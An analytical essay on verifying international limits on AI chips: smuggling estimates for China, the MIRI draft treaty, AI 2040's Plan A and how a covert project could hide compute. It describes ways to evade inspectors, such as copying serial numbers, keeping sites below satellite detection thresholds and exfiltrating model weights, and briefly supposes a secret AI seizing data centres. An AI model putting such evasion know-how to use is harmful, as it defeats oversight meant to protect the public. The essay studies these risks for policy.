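If 150,000 of the known H100-equivalents reached China and investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled there would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they found a tenth, and under 190,000 if they found four-fifths. Nobody knows the true share. Epoch AI's central guess of about a quarter is influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. To allow for this uncertainty, its model repeatedly drew a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculated the total. The median was about 530,000.

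The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result is about 700,000 chips.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges behind it, which is justified only if the two methods are wrong for different reasons. Both rely heavily on investigative journalism and probably count some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty may well be larger. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower. They offer little independent support, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

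By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing them legally or making them itself. Adding the smuggled chips gives these totals:

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | about 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | about 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | about 2.8 million | 57% |

With this estimate, inspectors could have done little to check whether China's declaration was complete. If China had owned 2.8 million H100-equivalents and declared only 1.5 million, the declaration would still have been within the estimated range. The undeclared 1.3 million would be enough to fill 260 buildings with 5,000 each. Governments, with their intelligence services, should be able to make better estimates than a research group, although Western estimates of the Soviet chemical stockpile were also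 very uncertain.

China's government may not know the total either. It would have to ask companies to report chips they had bought from smugglers, and some might keep quiet, so even an honest declaration could be incomplete.

### Following the chips

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

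The subtraction is possible because sellers recorded the purchases. But a gap of 50,000 chips doesn't show where those chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

Smaller consignments are harder to follow. In February 2025 Singapore charged several people with fraud for allegedly claiming that Nvidia servers were for a Singapore company. Prosecutors say the servers went to Malaysia and then to a third destination, which prosecutors have not identified. Epoch AI counts this case as about 5,600 H100s, slightly more than the 5,000 chips the state hides in the earlier examples. Investigators could draw on the police, the seller and the shipping records, but the chips' final location is still not public.

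Inspectors who check only serial numbers can miss smuggled servers. In December 2024, The Information reported that smugglers who were told of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched open records and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, also reported purchases by universities under American sanctions. The 56 chips are less than a hundredth of one per cent of Epoch AI's median, though C4ADS thinks its counts almost certainly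 understate the trade.

A finished AI model can also contain clues about which chips trained it. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model on H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie if it had used banned H100s. But many of the model's design features make sense only for chips with slow connections, which is good evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. In an inspector's terms, this supports the correctness of DeepSeek's account but not its completeness, because the company could have had other chips as well. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, wrote that DeepSeek and its parent company also had at least 10,000 H100s.

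### Help from China's intelligence service

On 21 November 2026 the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years running a campaign to get around Western chip controls. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and gathers intelligence on the chip industry, according to The Hitavada's summary, *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The Times's sources were unnamed serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

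Such officials may want tighter controls, so their account warrants some caution, but it is plausible. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that Chen has repeatedly described fighting Western technology restrictions as an important responsibility of his agency. China has called related allegations of spying on Nvidia's chief executive "pure fabrication".

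If the report is right, a Chinese state agency already has experience moving chips secretly and contacts with the people who do it, both of which would be useful to a covert project. But the report describes the agency helping companies, not building a secret reserve of its own. A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that $3.6 billion in government money passed through companies linked to a businesswoman at the centre of the scandal. Some of that money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research behind the article did not establish whether the Chinese military had used the chips.

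China's trade policy is also evidence against a national rush to stockpile foreign chips. When the United States allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the better H200 case by case, and Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few. A government that expected a cap on its total stock would have good reason to buy every chip it legally could. China seems to have cared more about creating a market for its own chip makers.

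### Why smugglers are a poor guide to covert projects

A smuggler has to deceive sellers and customs officers, but only until the chips reach China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so a university can list them in its procurement records. A state running a covert project could use chips it already owned, without moving them across a border, but it would have to hide them at home for as long as they ran. The smuggling estimates are therefore strong evidence that buyers can get chips past foreign controls, but almost no evidence on whether a state could keep a data centre secret from inspectors inside the country.

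The buyers' motives also differ from those in the two-state model, where a state gains from a hidden stock by having chips that its rival has given up. Nobody has measured how smuggled chips are used, but the known customers suggest that they are used mostly for ordinary business and research. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances, and a dealer said that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Such buyers want computing power whether or not a foreign government is hiding chips.

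US export controls limit what China can buy but not how many chips American companies can own, so this evidence can't show how the United States would behave before a limit on its own stock. China also never agreed to the controls. When Chinese companies evade them, China breaks no promise, and the United States has no agreement to leave.

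## The MIRI draft agreement: estimates of hidden chips and researchers

China never agreed to the American export controls, but a treaty would bind both countries, so a state that hid chips would be breaking its own commitment. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they fear superintelligence would cause human extinction. They accept that neither government would sign the treaty today, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the draft an example of what an agreement could look like.

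### What the draft would require

The draft agreement would require states to move their AI chips to declared sites where inspectors could monitor their use. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to move these clusters and hand over a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing AI models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would prevent the kind of dispute that arose after Iraq destroyed weapons without inspectors present.

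The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The draft would ban a training run as large as the one for DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train models outside monitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

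Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members promise not to retaliate if such an action is measured. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other states may still attack it after it leaves if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

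Under the draft agreement, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, at least formally, gives states no such veto. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and the threat of a strike.

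### Why these terms reward early diversion

A hidden stock of chips is worth more when less is allowed openly, and this draft bans ordinary frontier training altogether. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about 12 days, and the 5,000 chips in the earlier examples would take just over two days. In the two-state model, quadrupling both the gain from hiding and the loss to the rival raised the detection rate inspectors needed from 27 to 63 per cent.

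The register would also give each government a list of the other's data centres, and the agreement sets out when one government may destroy the other's. A state that feared the agreement might collapse could not protect its declared clusters by leaving, so it could count on keeping only the chips it had never declared.

The likely route to such a treaty would give states plenty of time to prepare. In the path Scher and colleagues sketch, states first make joint declarations, then exchange data confidentially, and only later accept binding limits. They also consider registering the largest clusters first, but acknowledge that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips. The treaty text allows 120 days to register all the clusters, but in their timetable clusters of 16 to 100 chips take up to two years. To compensate, they want governments to start tracking each other's chips before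 the agreement takes effect.

Other parts of the plan weaken the motive to cheat. Declared chips can still earn money by running existing models, so a state that hides them gives up that income. More importantly, Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign only if their leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. A leader who was sure of this would gain nothing from winning the race, even against a rival that was cheating.

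That is a good answer for leaders who are convinced, but not for a government that signs under pressure or officials who privately disagree. Soviet generals kept developing nerve agents after Gorbachev announced an end to production. Even convinced leaders might waver if they suspected a rival of cheating. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

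### How many chips would escape

In a follow-up post answering the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. States might hide some before the agreement, and others might be adapted from ordinary gaming chips, though this would be easy to detect. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents Epoch AI finds*, so MIRI's range is 0.07 to 3.3 per cent of the total. The top of the range is below the median estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but most of those chips seem to belong to ordinary businesses, which might well register them.

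The post says that nobody knows the true number, but that it is probably low enough not to be a major concern. Whether it is a concern depends heavily on who has the chips. If 10,000 chips in one building ran for a year at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a hundred times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The same number scattered among hundreds of small owners would be much less dangerous. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightened the draft's definition of a cluster to make it harder for a cheat to link many small sites. The post's guess covers both concentrated and scattered chips and includes no separate figure for a single government's hidden stock.

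Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site must be to escape outsiders' notice. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, it would be about 7,000. The table lists their findings alongside Scher and colleagues' calculations of how long each site would need to reach the banned level of training.

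| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one open-source test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. On the other hand, this way of counting assumes that nobody has disguised the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried hard to conceal a site might hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although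 the upper end would be difficult.

Sales records show more about who owns chips than about where they are. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but Epoch AI, which searched only for large facilities, has identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the total. The 4.5 million untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. About 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, and Epoch AI says the other owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories.

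Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is twice the top of MIRI's range, so the public evidence is consistent with MIRI's guess but does little to narrow it.

### Why detection fails first

An agreement based on chips has to control the declared ones, keep new ones from disappearing, and find any that a state has already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other two tasks do.

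Inspectors at a declared site can watch every chip, however few a violation takes, and can cut the power if they are still in doubt. They can also count new chips at the handful of factories that make them. Both jobs become more expensive as smaller quantities begin to matter, but there is no quantity below which either stops working. Hidden sites, however, become harder to find as they get smaller, because they leave fainter clues and more innocent buildings look like them. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about as much power as the smallest of these.

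The computing needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, at that pace it would take 10,000 in just over two years, which is about the number at which satellites stop reliably detecting hidden chips. About two years after that, it would take 1,000. A state that hid a small stock on the entry date could therefore wait for better methods, so the agreement has to slow research as well as limit chips.

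### Watching researchers

AI research leaves much less to find than a large data centre does. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, well below the draft's limit of 16. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers need bigger machines to tell which are useful. This is why the draft allows only listed methods in medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest secret research, but a project with its own hidden chips could avoid that check.

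Researchers are easier to count than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In its follow-up post, MIRI guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, but it calls this an uncertain gut estimate. Scher (2026) informally guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. That is plausible for private companies, but the law is a weaker deterrent when a government runs the secret project.

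MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they break, but it knows of no good estimate of how fast. Even if 10 per cent fail each year, better methods can make the remaining chips more useful than the original stock.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Years until 10,000 chips can do what takes 100,000 today | Yearly change in what the hidden stock can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 2.1 | +170% |
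| One-third of it | 6.3 | +30% |
| One-tenth of it | 21 | About zero |

On these assumptions, stopping the top 500 researchers would delay the problem by about four years, but a hidden stock would keep its value unless progress fell to about a tenth of its current pace.

To check that researchers have stopped, the draft proposes interviewing them, monitoring their employment, and stationing auditors inside high-risk organisations. If a company such as OpenAI turned to building products with existing models, American and Chinese auditors would work there full time to confirm that it was doing nothing else. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.

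Outsiders can sometimes infer that a secret project exists when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging him to build an atomic bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

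Flyorov could draw this conclusion because nuclear physicists had been publishing openly until then. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and the draft would forbid anyone to publish banned research. A lack of publications would then be normal, and inspectors could learn very little from it.

Employment records could partly replace publications. If 10 per cent of 5,000 researchers change jobs each year, inspectors would have 500 moves to check, and a covert project that recruited 50 of the researchers who moved would account for a tenth of the total. If inspectors checked only the top 500 researchers, they would have about 50 moves a year to check, which supports MIRI's view that following so few people would not be very hard.

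A state that expected this could move its people before anyone had drawn up a list. The draft gives states 120 days to register their chips but sets no deadline for identifying researchers. A state might also recruit capable people who were not yet well known, or leave its best researchers in their open jobs and consult them privately, much as Iran kept its weapons scientists in institutions with legitimate work.

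Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more promising for finding covert projects than most of the 28 methods he reviews. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum but not money, though Scher recommends considering payments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

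### When AI systems do the research

Monitoring researchers is useful only while AI research needs them. Scher writes that most AI research requires both human experts and computing power for now, but that a covert project will need only computing power once AI models are good enough at research. The follow-up post assumed that AI systems were not yet driving progress and warned that this could change soon.

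In June 2026, Scher thought people were still important to AI research, although the leading companies were working to automate it. He expects this to change substantially within the next several years, and thinks AI systems will probably do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

As AI systems take over more of the work, a covert project will need fewer people, which makes a whistleblower less likely. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. The project would still need technicians to run the building.

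AI systems can also do research, so a state could use hidden chips both to run experiments and to replace much of the human labour. It would need a copy of a capable model, which it could make before the entry date and store on a single drive. Counting chips would not reveal that copy. Scher suggests scanning the work that AI models do on declared chips for signs of banned research, and notes that people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of humans. But inspectors could scan only the chips they know about.

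Scher and colleagues say that the world needs to stop before it trains systems that can substantially automate AI research, and that later agreements would need more intrusive controls. If they are right about the pace of automation, governments have several years at most. After that, finding hidden chips would matter more, because monitoring researchers could no longer compensate as much for chips that inspectors miss.

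### Objections and replies

MIRI concedes that it has no good working definition of restricted research. Inspectors cannot easily enforce a ban with unclear limits, and a government could claim that its secret work was legal. To address this, the draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. This is far quicker than the process under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members did not list the Novichok agents until 2019. But the United States or China could veto a permanent change that would expose its own project.

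Another objection is that a country outside the treaty could continue AI development, or let a member do secret research on its territory. In a separate reply, MIRI argues that a coalition with the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips, so outsiders would soon run short. It adds that members would offer reluctant countries access to supervised computing, and could arrest their own citizens who went abroad to do banned research. This reply is strong for large training runs but weaker for early experiments that need only a few chips, which a member could send abroad with the researchers.

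The plan would also be extremely intrusive. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues answer that automated checks could report possible violations and nothing else, and that the current race might leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. They expect frightened leaders to accept even very invasive inspections, a situation that the follow-up post calls "verification at gunpoint".

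The MIRI draft agreement gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies may refuse to open their data centres fully. These organisations are also the most likely to run a covert project, and they would have a lawful reason to keep inspectors out of some rooms.

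## The AI 2040 "Plan A" estimate of a covert project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes letting frontier AI development continue slowly under joint supervision, whereas the MIRI draft would halt it. It also estimates how far a secret project could get in the meantime. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 without the deal. It calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

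### How the deal would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would bring AI chips under inspection. Both would order the few companies that design and make the chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would find the largest data centres by their size and power use, and trace most other chips through sales records. All the chips would then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

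The two countries would then jointly raise a limit on how capable AI could be. By the mid-2030s AI would match the best human experts, and it would stay at that level for several years while AI systems worked on making their successors safe. Companies would have to publish their training code and methods but could keep model weights and some data secret. Plan A opposes surveillance of researchers, which the MIRI draft relies on, so it depends even more heavily than that draft on finding the chips.

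In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by diverting chips before the deal and running them at a secret site under a hydroelectric dam. AI 2040 "Plan A" assumes that this project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

### Whose chips are missing?

Alexander reports that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He then concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were under audit, and imagines China hiding 1.5 per cent of its own compute. These are different claims, because China owns only a fraction of the world's chips.

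The Plan A supplement on covert projects estimates with 80 per cent confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the scenario's authors, gives the median as roughly 0.5 per cent and guesses that an American project could hide a similar amount.

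China had about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, counting smuggled chips. If it still had an eighth in 2029, hiding 0.5 per cent of the world's compute would mean hiding 4 per cent of its own, and hiding 1.4 per cent would mean hiding 11 per cent. In the second case, American auditors could be confident of having seen perhaps nine-tenths of China's chips, which is much less reassuring than Alexander's figure.

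Public research today falls far short of even 98.5 per cent, having found the sites of only 15 per cent of frontier chips. Governments could do much better because they can force companies to hand over records. But Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger than the whole stock in the scenario's branch, though the smuggled chips seem to be spread among many ordinary businesses.

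The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, so its estimate depends on the notice period. If China diverted the same share of new chips for two years instead of one, it would hide only about 40 per cent more, because the world's stock is growing so fast. That stock would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to get from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 to 200 million three years later.

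At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would also draw 700 megawatts, which presumably explains the dam. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even at a third of that power the site would need over 200 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined state might, with difficulty, hide a site of up to about 100 megawatts. China could split the chips among several smaller sites, but each extra site would give someone another chance to notice.

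### Why a year's work might take more than ten

The deal takes full effect in early 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence. One reader asked why the covert project would need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence, especially if everyone else published their research.

An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. Before the deal, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project would have. If six or seven leading companies shared that half equally, each would have about 15 million, 30 times as many as the covert project.

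The reply is sound but incomplete. A year of racing with 100 million H100-equivalents would produce a great deal of research, but how long a smaller project would take to match it depends on how strongly compute limits research. The table shows how long a covert project would need to repeat one year of the whole world's AI research under two assumptions. The first is that the pace of research is proportional to compute. The second, which Li Gan used in his model of a pause, is that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace.

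| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Years needed if pace is proportional to compute | Years needed on Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low) | 200,000 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.25% (the branch) | 500,000 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.5% (median) | 1 million | 100 | 10 |
| 1.4% (high) | 2.8 million | 36 | 6 |

On Gan's assumption, the project would take 14 years with the branch's 500,000 chips, close to Plan A's own answer. But Plan A's median estimate of the hidden stock is twice as large, and with that many chips the project would finish in about ten years, just as the deal reaches its goal in 2040. With a stock at the top of Plan A's range, it would finish in about 2036. The branch therefore gives the project less compute than Plan A estimates China could divert. The reader who quoted the supplement gave its median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the branch's figure,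 and an author replied that this was before allowing for detection.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the project would need to repeat only what one leading company would have done in that year, which would take about five and a half years on Gan's assumption. It also leaves out chip failures, which would slow the project. Another reader thought that most chips break after about five years of use. If half of them failed every five years, only 125,000 of the original 500,000 would be left after ten years, and the project could not easily replace the rest.

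A more serious problem is that companies in Plan A will have legal AI as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s. The reader who asked about the delay also asked why the covert project didn't start from that AI. The answer depends on security. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards who search everyone for storage drives. If a spy still got a copy out, the covert project could skip most of the work in the table and run many copies of the stolen model on its hidden chips. Auditors could miss this even if they accounted for every declared chip.

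### What open research gives a covert project

Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, partly so that outsiders can check whether the methods are safe, but a covert project can read them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this policy with two more secretive ones, assuming that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from training with more compute. A covert project can copy published algorithms, but it benefits from other people's training compute only if it steals the finished weights.

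| Policy | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all code and methods | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Let auditors publish redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate auditors almost completely | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

With full publication, for example, the total is half of 67 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or about 38 per cent. The post labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but its totals add up only if they are the share that leaks. The algorithm figures come from the scenario's supplement on transparency, and the rest are the post's estimates.

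"Plan A" therefore calls for AI to improve mainly by using more compute, which a covert project can't download, while regulators hold back new algorithms. It also predicts that publication would slow research, because competitors could immediately copy anything a company discovered. Critics in the AI Futures Project's online discussion doubted this, arguing that a company that published first would still have a head start and that researchers like to publish, which is partly why DeepMind and the early OpenAI could recruit them. According to someone from a podcast that interviewed co-author Romeo Dean, he conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

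The weakest point in the estimate is probably whether governments could slow algorithmic progress. One critic didn't think they could slow it by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that quietly makes its model smarter. American officials are busy with other complaints, rivals copy the method, and it is in use everywhere by the time anyone finds a safety problem.

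At the current pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At half that pace, it would fall about 240-fold in ten years, so 500,000 hidden chips could do what 120 million could do in 2029, which is more chips than the whole world was using for AI research that year. If regulators cut the pace to a tenth, the gain over ten years would be only threefold. The case against the covert project in "Plan A" depends on a gain much closer to threefold.

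Progress could also come in a sudden jump. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but a reader pointed out that, by one common estimate, a human brain does about as many calculations per second as a single H100. If that is about right, 500,000 chips have the raw speed of 500,000 brains, and nobody can rule out a method that uses them far better than today's methods do. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps only very large projects. That is a good reason not to worry about a hobbyist with a few chips, but it is much less reassuring about a project with 500,000, which could do in a year more than a thousand times the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3.

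A published jump in efficiency would help a cheat more than it helped honest companies, because the ceiling would stop honest companies from using it in full. Some readers therefore wanted governments to restrict publication, with Chinese officials posted in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. One participant asked how this would keep the deal stable, since both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret. This objection seems right. Secrecy would keep new methods from terrorists and small states, but not from the United States and China, which are the countries best able to run a covert project. If the methods were published, everyone would at least know that the danger had grown.

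### How likely is it to work?

AI Futures Project puts the chance that the covert project in the branch stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that China would not think it worth trying. The conclusion doesn't follow from the probability alone. At exactly 10 per cent, a project is worthwhile if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, and expected no more than sanctions if caught, might well try.

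Signing the deal would slow America down whether or not China cheated. One reader objected that this slowdown could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. That goal would give China a reason to sign but not to cheat, and the more China values the slowdown, the more it has to lose if its cheating ends the deal.

Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the overall risk at around 20 per cent, including cases in which a covert project is only on track to overtake the deal and forces the other side to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, because a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would give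 a total of 19 per cent only if both countries were certain to try, and the same post says that neither may try at all. The wider definition probably accounts for part of the gap, and the larger hidden stock in the supplement may explain some of the rest.

Another co-author estimates a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a breakdown would have slightly better outcomes than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3, but still considers a breakdown the bigger danger because it is much more likely. The two risks overlap, because evidence of a covert project, or a mistaken report of one, is among the more obvious ways for such a deal to end.

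Both risks depend on how early the deal starts. One author says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI systems are already doing most AI research, because less work remains for the hidden chips. The scenario begins about a year before AI fully automates coding. If governments wait longer, the table's "one year of work" might become a few months.

### A hidden stock under a slowdown and under a shutdown

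In Plan A the declared stock keeps growing. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A starting total of 200 million H100-equivalents would reach about 20 billion in 2033, and the hidden 500,000 would fall from 0.25 per cent of the total to 0.0025 per cent.

Under a full shutdown, called Plan S, the hidden chips could be almost the only ones used for frontier research. One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in Plan A but might in Plan S. By 2040, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart AI, the secret project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. Wiesner similarly argued that hidden missiles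 matter more as the legal forces shrink.

The author was answering a reader who wanted to destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that supply them. The reader thought that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a breakdown would be far less dangerous than in Plan A. He put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent, and expected the other side to bomb it. He also argued that a secret AI could do less harm without the huge data centres and robot factories that it could take over in Plan A.

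Declared chips help honest states respond to a secret project, but a cheat might also capture them, which limits how far the missile comparison applies. The author conceded that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. The reader's prediction that governments frightened enough to destroy their chip factories would not cheat was less convincing. Another participant replied that such governments would agree on a lower limit and then have the same incentive to break it.

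Growth in the declared stock also makes later diversion harder to detect. Inspectors must account for 99.75 per cent of chips to rule out 500,000 missing from a stock of 200 million, and 99.9975 per cent if the stock is 20 billion. A larger stock makes each hidden chip matter less, but only if inspectors can prevent leaks from it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson's main objection is that all this new compute is "dry tinder". The deal holds back software while hardware piles up, so if it collapses, AI could advance much faster than it would have without a deal.

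Plan A's remedy is to put the chips where their owners can't defend them. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys its own chips as it leaves so that the other can't seize them, ideally without anyone firing a missile. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage each other's projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that if the sites were further from the opponent, the two sides would be more likely to fight over the data centres, hold on to them or leave them intact.

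Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", smaller than its working stock, to fall back on if the deal broke down. The two reserves would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal.

The plan would be hard for both governments to carry out because they would have to act during a crisis. By 2033 in the scenario, every American receives a $25,000 annual dividend from an economy that runs on these chips, and a president would have to order the chips destroyed. The prospect of such a loss is a strong reason to keep the deal, but it deters a covert project less, since a state that expects its project to stay hidden does not expect the deal to end.

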